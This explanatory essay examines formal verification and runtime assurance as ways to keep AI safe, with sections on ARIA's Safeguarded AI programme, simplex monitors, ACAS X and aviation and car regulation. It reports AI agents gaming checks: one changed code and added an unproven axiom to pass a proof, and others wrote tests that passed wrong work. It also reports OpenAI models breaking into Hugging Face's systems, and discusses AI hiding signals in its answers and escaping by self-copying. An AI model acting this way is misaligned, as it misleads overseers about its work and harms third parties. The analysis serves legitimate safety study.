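Agents sometimes cheat or fool themselves. In the xv6 project, one agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug that the agent didn't notice. To get around this, it changed the code and added an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built programs to check the answers of other software, and the agents' own tests repeatedly passed when the work was wrong. One test compared no files because it had the wrong file names. The paper concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. Such checks are fairly easy to set up for proofs. Ye and colleagues, for example,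 copied each agent's work into a fresh version of the project and rejected any proof that relied on an axiom the agent had added.

### Why ARIA changed its plans

The British agency ARIA had expected to fund some of these abilities through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose original plan included mathematical tools and specialised AI models that could use them. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money to the tools. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, who was also the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the same abilities anyway. The xv6 project supports this judgement, since its researchers used Claude Code, an ordinary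 commercial coding agent.

A second change is less encouraging for advocates of gatekeepers. ARIA had hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection against an openly available model if the user chooses not to install one.

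The revised plan of May 2026 aims to make society harder to attack. Ammann wants to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and let people write and audit the specifications. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and waterworks. Ammann hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

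ARIA abandoned gatekeepers because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, not because an experiment had failed. Its decisions are therefore evidence that verification is getting easier, but also that this won't persuade everyone to use gatekeepers.

### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Ammann had earlier answered the main critics of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argued that any proof about the physical world is really a proof about a simplified model of it. For example, engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. Similarly, if a second valve leaks another centimetre a minute into the chemical tank, the six-minute plan could raise the level to 204 centimetres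 even though the proof is valid.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps for some things it never will. If the engineers suspect a leak, they can widen the range from 2–3 centimetres a minute to 2–5. The verifier will then approve openings of up to four minutes instead of six. The plant loses some performance, but the guarantee holds as long as the true rate is within the wider range.

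This is a good answer to the charge that models are imprecise, but a weaker one to the worry about unforeseen causes of failure, because engineers can widen a range only for something they know to include. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the real system for signs that the world model is wrong.

Writing the assumptions down at least helps people find mistakes in them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an existing formal description of the RISC-V type of processor as part of their world model, and discovered an error in it when a proof failed. They also compared their model with a real circuit board. In another case the model was right, and xv6's developers had missed a fault that would appear on processors that follow the standard, because they had tested the system only on an emulator with a non-standard default setting. But people design processors and write down how they should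 behave, and nobody has a comparable description of a human body.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem to the world model. Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety. He thinks proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

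Advocates of formal verification responded with narrower specifications. Ammann suggested checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and acknowledged that this would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her article, Omohundro said the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on a list approved by a biosafety board. Either would be far easier than proving a sequence safe for humans, but would also guarantee less. Ammann's test would not catch a crop disease, and Omohundro's proof would be only as reliable as the board's understanding of biology. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that these proposals move the hard problem elsewhere. That can still be worthwhile if the problem ends up with people who can examine it openly, instead of inside a network that nobody can read.

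Ammann's other main reply is that many developers could share the cost of assurance. Developers have to repeat safety tests for every new model, but a world model and specification for a power grid could serve every AI system that helps to run it. The cost per system would fall as more of them used the same proof tools. In Christiano's terms, most of the alignment tax would be a one-time cost. This is plausible for a grid, because its equipment changes slowly and grid operators face similar problems, but much less plausible for an office assistant that gets a different request every few minutes.

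Commenting on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. Another commenter replied that the proposals were less than two years old and that projects to test them already had funding.

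Since then, the xv6 and SafeJIT projects have produced impressive examples of AI-written verified software. But Hatfield-Dodds already supported using AI in this way, and neither project demonstrates a gatekeeper safely controlling a powerful AI system in the physical world. ARIA's cancelled funding round might have produced such a demonstration. Some smaller projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

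### From software to general-purpose agents

The approach works best for software, where people can state many requirements exactly and the program's environment is also code. Software is a large part of what AI companies sell, so this is a substantial reply to the competitiveness objection. A company can have the best available network write a program, require a proof that the program meets its specification, and run it without trusting the network. The company may lose little performance if the program does a task such as managing files or sorting records. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and the evidence supports this doubt for tasks such as recognising photographs or understanding a letter.

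Ammann thinks the approach suits physical systems with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, though operators would have to accept some lost performance whenever a gatekeeper blocked a harmless plan.

She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues list a medical adviser among their possible applications, with a specification that requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, but nobody knows how to express that requirement mathematically. They suggest a specification could use a neural network to recognise a concept such as harm. The guarantee would then depend on that network's accuracy, and a capable AI system searching for plans that meet the specification might find harmful ones that the network wrongly classifies as harmless.

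People are also very hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for a range of things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is. A self-driving car can treat pedestrians this way, because there is a limit to how fast they can move. But there is no similar limit on how someone might react to a message. If the world model allowed for every possible reaction, the verifier could never approve a message, because the reader might always do something harmful with it.

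A clever AI system might also hide a signal or a harmful side effect in its choice among several acceptable answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit beyond the answer. This would work for a calculation with a single solution, but a business plan or a letter to a patient has no single correct version. A company that sold only answers with such proofs could not offer most of what people use chatbots for.

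Partial guarantees for general-purpose agents are more realistic. They might resemble those for xv6, which lets a user run an unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the program cannot corrupt the kernel or change any file that it did not already have open when it started. But it can still display anything, including a fake command prompt, so their theorem guarantees nothing about what appears on the screen until the computer restarts. A developer could put an AI agent behind a similar barrier and prove that it cannot alter a company's records itself, but nobody can yet prove that it won't persuade an employee to alter them.

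## Could assured designs be kept for high-stakes uses while trained models serve elsewhere?

Nobody can yet assure a general-purpose agent, but much of what such agents do doesn't need assurance. A hospital could use the best available chatbot to draft letters and plan rotas, and require an assurable design for the program that controls its infusion pumps. The alignment tax would then apply only to the pump program. If the hospital had 20 equally valuable uses for AI, and the assured pump program did its job 30% less well than a trained network would, the average loss across all 20 would be 1.5%. If a regulator held every maker of pump software to the same standard, none of them would lose sales to a less careful rival.

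Reserving assured designs for high-stakes uses seems to answer most of the competitiveness objection, since nobody has to give up deep learning in the markets where it is furthest ahead. Rudin makes a version of this argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. The competitive loss may be even smaller, because developers can keep neural networks in some critical functions too.

### A simple controller that can take over

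In runtime assurance, a simple verified controller takes over when an unverified one is about to push the system outside safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of the classic design, called simplex. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A backup controller can do something simple and safe, such as braking. A monitor tracks the system and selects which controller's commands take effect. Engineers verify the backup and the monitor, but not the primary controller.

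Suppose a network is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 40 metres to stop:

*stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.*

If the monitor checks the gap every half second, the car covers 10 metres between checks. The backup needs 40 metres to stop the car, so it must take over once the gap is under 50 metres. At 52 metres the network can keep control, because the gap will still be 42 metres at the next check. At 48 metres, waiting for the next check would leave only 38 metres, which is too short.

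The 50-metre limit assumes that the network doesn't speed up. Since nobody has verified the network, the monitor should allow for the worst command it could give. If the car can gain 3 metres per second every second, the limit rises to about 57 metres. More frequent checks give the network more freedom, and a check every tenth of a second lowers the original limit to 42 metres. But if the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a monitor that still uses 50 will act too late. As with a gatekeeper, the proof depends on the accuracy of the world model.

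The backup controller can't overtake, read road signs or navigate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it doesn't have to, because the simplex design separates what a controller can do from its authority to act. Developers therefore need only an analysable way to stop the car, rather than an analysable driver as good as the network.

*SOTER* (2018) gives a rare measurement of how much this slows a system down. A drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a short course with an unverified autopilot, which sometimes led to collisions. It took 14 seconds with runtime assurance (40% longer) and 24 seconds with only the verified controller (140% longer).

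In 104 hours of simulated flying, the unverified software was in control more than 96% of the time, and the verified controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had signaled the switch to a verified controller, but the computer didn't run that controller soon enough. The researchers believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but the operating system would then need assurance too.

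### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Even a simple backup can be hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement, so that both controllers can be neural networks. For a car, their version works like this:

1. The network proposes a command for the next moment.
2. The backup controller extends the command into a complete plan, such as carrying it out, steering to the side of the road and stopping.
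3. The monitor calculates where the plan could take the car. If the car stays safe throughout, the monitor stores the plan and the car carries out its first step.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the car continues with the last plan that passed.

The safety proof shows that the car always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. The car starts with a safe plan, the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and whatever remains of a safe plan after its first step is also safe. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but with the monitor in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

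Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI like this design because the monitor has to check the powerful system's commands only a step or two ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses it to answer the complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless. A short guarantee is enough if the system can always return to a safe state when the guarantee expires.

However, the proof assumes an accurate model of the system and a plan that ends in a permanently safe state. A car can reach one by parking, and a drone by landing. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fast aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes, though they would eventually run out of fuel. A medical adviser has no equivalent safe state, since refusing to answer may leave a patient untreated.

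The monitor also needs information about its surroundings. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a self-taxiing aircraft whose network finds the centre of the taxiway from camera images. Its slides raise the question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. In the car, radar can measure the distance to a lorry without a trained network. But if only a trained network can distinguish a child from a blowing plastic bag, the monitor must either rely on that network or brake for both.

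### Automatic rescue in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force already uses a system that takes over automatically to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the aircraft and pulls it up when a crash is imminent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

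In Auto GCAS, the unverified controller is the human pilot. The same principle would apply to a neural network, because the takeover depends on where the aircraft is heading, not on who or what is flying it.

Networks have flown fighters too. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that machine-learning agents flew a jet, the X-62A, in practice dogfights and came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Breaking Defense adds that engineers had put fail-safes in place and that, according to a DARPA video, the jet never broke human norms for safe flight. But the programme made only 21 test flights. Even if all of them had used the same software, a clean record would be statistically compatible with a violation on one flight in eight.

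### ACAS X

Airliners are the best example of an assured design working alongside less certain ones. Air traffic controllers and pilots normally keep aircraft apart. If they fail, an independent system on board tells the pilot to climb or descend, usually in the last minute before a predicted collision. Since the 1990s this system has been TCAS, a large collection of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots obey. But TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and a small change to one rule can have effects that are hard to predict.

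Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that gives a penalty for each possible instruction in each situation, including the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time until they are horizontally close. A computer calculates the penalties in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, working backwards from the moment of collision and averaging over what might happen next.

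Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. Without an alert, a 0.1% risk of collision has an expected penalty of 10 points. If telling the pilot to climb cuts the risk to 0.001%, the expected penalty falls to 1.1 points, 0.1 for the remaining risk and 1 for the alert, so the system gives the instruction. If the risk without an alert were only 0.005%, the expected penalty would be 0.5 points, less than the penalty for any alert, so the system would give no alert.

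ACAS X is analysable because engineers can trace any instruction back to its model and the penalties it assigns to outcomes, and can dispute either. It also seems to outperform TCAS, whose rules it replaces. Its developers reported that, after 15 months of tuning, it had a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 59% fewer alerts.

Gaining approval took much longer than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting the project around 2010. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests and then evaluated it in ordinary operations for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that both stages exposed faults the developers had to correct. In February 2025 the European Union (2025) published a rule allowing large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa in place of the latest TCAS logic. The International Federation of Airworthiness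 reports that ACAS Xa is now replacing TCAS as airlines update their electronics. A developer that took 15 years to release a chatbot would go out of business, but airlines can't buy a rival's collision-avoidance system unless it has been through the same process.

A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is at an earlier stage. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes 33 test encounters over Long Island Sound. In 12 of them, the helicopter was set to carry out the avoidance manoeuvre automatically. The pilots never overrode the system's instructions, though they judged several unacceptable.

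An assured system protects only against the dangers in its specification. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., even though the collision-avoidance system TCAS had, according to Katz and colleagues, performed as intended.

### When a network gets inside the assured part

A practical drawback of ACAS X is the size of its tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory needed at 4 gigabytes or more, while a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the tables, and these became the ACAS Xu networks that verification researchers now use as test cases.

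Those proofs cover one instruction at a time, but an encounter involves a series of instructions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked an early set of the networks over whole encounters. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight, and still found the system unsafe.

To repair such networks, Christensen and colleagues ran theirs on every entry in the table and recorded the mistakes. The network for horizontal manoeuvres was right on 99.65% of entries and the one for vertical manoeuvres on 97.77%. They put the correct answers for the remaining entries in a smaller table, which the system consults before it uses the network. The combined systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively and reproduce the original tables exactly. Even a bad network would be safe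 with this method, though it would need a larger table of corrections.

Their guarantee covers only the points in the table, so the system has to round each real situation to the nearest point. They also used simplified versions of ACAS X, one of which assumes both aircraft always fly at the same fixed speed. More fundamentally, the method requires someone to know the right answer to every possible input beforehand, and no such table exists for the questions a doctor might ask.

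### Regulating the use instead of the model

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also want rules to depend on what people use AI for, but they don't ask for assured designs. They consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible, and want regulators and companies to set limits for each use, including limits on how much a system's answers may vary.

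Dhar and Sedoc base this on DBOT, a group of AI agents they built at New York University to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same answer if someone asks again the next day. DBOT's answers vary, though about two-thirds fall within roughly 7% of their average. If the average for a share is $100, that means between $93 and $107, and if the answers follow a bell curve, about one in 20 is more than $14 from the average. Dhar and Sedoc would trust the system much less if the figure were 30% instead of 7%. They think variation between answers might be welcome in a house design but not in finance or mental health care. For an AI companion, they suggest age checks, limits on the relationship and detection of users at risk.

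Finance is their model for how this could work. American regulators fined many brokers and banks in the 1990s, new laws followed, and firms set up compliance departments to prevent foreseeable harm.

Developers would give up very little under Dhar and Sedoc's proposal, since any network could stay on the market for some purpose. But although variation is easy to measure, low variation doesn't assure safety, because a system can be consistently wrong. Dhar and Sedoc also found that a new OpenAI model, apparently adjusted to flatter users less, gave gloomier assessments of financial markets. A company that had measured its product's behaviour with the old model would have to measure it again, even though the use hadn't changed.

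### General-purpose models in critical work

Both approaches depend on knowing where people use a model, and professionals often adopt chatbots without anyone's approval. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI such as ChatGPT in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier, and about a quarter of those users asked it for possible diagnoses. In an international survey the publisher Elsevier released in 2025, 48% of clinicians had used AI for work, up from 26% in 2024. These figures are probably out of date, and Elsevier's include specialised medical tools as well as chatbots.

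A hospital can buy an assured program for its infusion pumps and still have doctors who ask a chatbot what dose to enter. The pump program can reject a dose above a fixed maximum, but it can't detect when a permitted dose is wrong for the patient.

Informal use does less harm where something reliable checks the result. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of software developers used AI tools or planned to. If a developer has a chatbot write part of a flight-control program, the manufacturer can still test the program or demand a proof before anyone flies with it. But when a doctor asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, that doctor is often the only check on the answer.

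The line between high-stakes and low-stakes uses also shifts. Dhar and Sedoc themselves say that unforeseen uses are appearing very quickly. A tool that a clinic bought to summarise meetings may soon be summarising patients' records, and a doctor who prescribes from the summary is in effect using it as a medical device. A regulator could count every tool that might influence treatment as high-stakes, but that would cover most of a hospital's software, and the small alignment tax that made the division attractive would become a large one.

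Small stakes can also add up. One investor who gets pessimistic advice from a chatbot may lose a little money. If millions of investors use the same model and an update makes its advice more pessimistic, they may all sell at once. Each conversation would count as low-stakes, so a rule that classified uses one at a time would miss the danger.

### Risks from the model itself

Some of the gravest risks arise before a model has any use to classify as high-stakes. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model available only inside OpenAI. A rule about AI in hospitals or aircraft would not cover that model, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*,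 noted that Europe's rules may not cover it either.

A laboratory could apply runtime assurance to its own research models. Switching a model off is a good fallback, unless the model has already done something irreversible, such as copying itself elsewhere. The monitor would be harder to build. The car's monitor measures a distance and uses a formula to determine when to act, but nobody knows what to measure in a research model that would show as reliably that it is about to do harm.

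Reserving assured designs for high-stakes uses also wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon won't declare a high-stakes use or buy an assured product.

Assured designs can still limit what a dangerous model can damage, which is the aim of ARIA's revised programme. However capable an attacker's model is, it can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Countries could get this benefit without restricting anyone's research.

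Keeping assured designs for critical uses therefore protects people best against physical accidents, where engineers can measure the danger, predict how the system will move and keep a safe fallback ready. It also offers some protection against attacks on infrastructure. It does much less to prevent harm from bad advice that a professional acts on or mistakes that millions of users share, and almost nothing to stop a model from helping someone develop weapons or getting out of control in a laboratory. Assurance against those dangers would have to cover the general-purpose model itself, and the competitiveness objection applies in full to that requirement.

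## What do regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices let trained models do?

Aircraft, cars and medical devices had safety rules long before trained networks were good enough to use in them, so these industries are a practical test of the competitiveness objection's fourth premise, that a binding rule cannot pass or cannot be enforced. So far, aviation regulators have kept networks out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. US federal regulators let networks drive cars without approving them first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, mainly on evidence of how often their answers were right.

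### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

An airliner's designers must show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen, on average, no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, and assumed, rather arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potential failures of this kind:

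*(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.*

No test programme can confirm such a low rate. If a component runs for *T* hours without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, *T* would have to be about three billion hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of flying day and night.

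Regulators have never required that kind of evidence for ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard since 2011, engineers write down what a program must do, trace its code back to those requirements, and run tests until they have exercised the code thoroughly enough for the risk. In effect, aviation has long required its most critical software to be analysable, although the rules aren't worded that way.

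Trained networks can't supply this evidence. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why the usual tests fall short. Suppose a program has a line that makes the aircraft pull up below 500 feet. If every test takes place at 1,000 feet, that line never runs, and the engineers can see that they haven't tested it. But every neuron in a network does some arithmetic on every input, so a single test exercises the whole network and reveals almost nothing about untested cases.

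According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in July 2024, training also prevents engineers from tracing the aircraft's requirements down to the details of the design. The most detailed description of a network's behaviour is the network itself, and nobody can match its thousands of weights to anything the aircraft is supposed to do.

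The law itself is less of an obstacle. It requires a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects that wording to be adequate for trained networks. But there is no accepted way to show that a network complies. The FAA and NASA are exploring an approach in which a developer argues that the stated requirements are the right ones, that the system meets them, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers the last property, called innocuity, the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can search ordinary code for parts that serve no stated purpose, but they can't identify such parts in a network.

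Formal proof might fill the gap for small networks, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. On bigger networks, verifiers have mostly proved much weaker properties.

### Which levels of risk are open to networks

Aviation regulators grade each aircraft function by the worst effect its failure could have. The table gives the usual target for each grade and shows how European policy and the industry's draft standard treat trained networks.

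| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Closed |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Closed |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | Open to fixed networks trained on labelled examples |
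| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload | 1 in 1,000 | Open on the same terms |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No software assurance required |

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the AI programme manager of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as saying that the agency will initially bar learned components from levels A and B and, at other levels, accept only those trained offline by supervised learning, in which the developer supplies the right answer for each example. A developer also can't have a network assigned a lower level just because it is one part of a larger system.

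The FAA's roadmap sets no such formal limit, but the agency wants companies to start with low-risk functions and work upwards. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can assess a learned system before it flies, and must assess each new version. The FAA gives learning systems a low priority because nobody can check every version of a system that keeps changing in flight. In 2024 it thought the US and other countries might agree on methods for high-risk learned systems between 2027 and 2029.

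The draft industry standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has the same ceiling as EASA's policy. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, says developers must still start with the usual hazard assessment, and can't use the standard if the result is above level C. The committee's reason is that the technology is new.

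The amount of testing required also favours a limit at about this point. At level C, 1,000 aircraft could show that a component meets the target failure rate in under two weeks of failure-free flying. At level B they would need more than three years, and at level A the 340 years already mentioned. Regulators do not accept flying hours as a substitute for design evidence, and the test flights would have to resemble ordinary service. Still, a regulator that couldn't look inside a component could get reasonable evidence about its failure rate at level C, and almost none at level A.

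The committee started work in 2019 and planned to publish in June 2026. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the European group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It also lists a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in mid-2027.

One reason for the delay may be a disagreement about evidence. The draft concentrates on how the developer collected the data, trained the network and transferred it to the aircraft's computer. EASA calls this "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about this emphasis on process and wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Both agencies would probably need both kinds of evidence before raising the ceiling, because a careful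 process can still produce a bad network and measurements of the finished network can miss rare failures.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA also sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the lettered risk levels, so a system that only advises the crew can still be at level C if they might act on bad advice.

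In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements as technology-independent, so they don't prohibit neural networks by name. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). The consultation closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

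EASA has developed its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Symbolic AI includes the logic-based planners that critics of deep learning favour, but EASA added it alongside networks trained by reinforcement learning, without preferring either.

A developer must also provide explanations. Bezzecchi and colleagues list several ways to do this under EASA's guidance, including choosing a more interpretable design and producing heatmaps that show which parts of a picture influenced the network. If nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. A developer can therefore meet the requirement by choosing a more interpretable design, or by keeping a network that nobody can fully explain and adding protection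 around it.

EASA's treatment of tools may matter more than either rule for onboard networks. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs a level of approval that matches the risk. The FAA likewise holds companies responsible for their products and evidence, however they produced them. A coding agent could therefore write level A software if the code passed the same checks as human-written code. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended this arrangement.

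### What aviation has approved so far

The nearest thing to an approval in the United States is for a very modest product, a Collins Aerospace program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network and proposed it at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved a document setting out what evidence would show compliance. This approval settles how Collins can get the network certified, but doesn't certify a product.

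Collins had an unusual advantage because the network imitates an algorithm that engineers already understand, so they can compare the two on as many flights as they like. Christensen and colleagues had the same advantage when they corrected their collision-avoidance networks against the original tables.

PilotEye is a harder case because there is no older algorithm to compare it with. It uses cameras and a neural network to spot aircraft, drones and gliders that don't broadcast their position. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* dates the application for certification to December 2021. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 the Swiss developer, Daedalean, had completed two of four audits for approval at level C and expected certification by the end of the year. That October, nearly four years after the application, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that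 no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation.

Meanwhile, conventional software has kept improving. Since 2020 the FAA has certified Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. It navigates with satellite positioning, stored maps and other instruments, so it need not recognise a runway in a picture.

The FAA counts ACAS X as machine learning. But airliners carry it as a table that engineers can trace and dispute, so if this is machine learning, it's a kind that critics of deep learning can accept.

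### Cars: standards that allow for trained networks

A driverless car has to tell a child from a plastic bag, and no analysable system can do that well. If regulators had insisted on analysable designs, they would have kept driverless cars off ordinary streets.

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could regain control. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a bug. A network that fails to recognise a child in an unusual costume has not malfunctioned, because it has done exactly the calculation its parameters specify.

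Two later standards deal with this problem. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system hasn't malfunctioned but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define the conditions in which the system will operate, collect suitable data, look for weaknesses and set out an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of aviation's level C ceiling.

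ISO 26262 also lets a developer divide a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent components. For example, a network with no safety rating can plan the car's path if a separate component, built to rating D, can reject dangerous paths, as in runtime assurance. EASA does not let developers reduce a network's requirements in this way.

The United Nations writes vehicle regulations that many countries, including the members of the European Union, apply before a model goes on sale. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping on motorways. It contains a specification of the kind advocates of formal verification want. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as

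*time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,*

where the closing speed is in metres per second and 6 is the braking in metres per second squared. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the time is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Any closer, and the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable. It applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand.

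The formula doesn't cover how the car recognises other vehicles, so a manufacturer can use a trained network for that. But a motorway has few kinds of road user, and nobody has a similar formula for a busy street. For automated driving in general, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote that June. Under the draft, the manufacturer has to present a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence), then undergo audits and tests, and monitor the cars in service.

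### How driverless taxis reached American roads

Under a 1966 American law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve the vehicles before sale. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate crashes and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

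States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and received permission to charge for rides throughout San Francisco, day and night, in August 2023. Its cars use trained networks to recognise their surroundings, predict what other road users will do and help plan a path. Waymo says a separate onboard layer checks the planned path.

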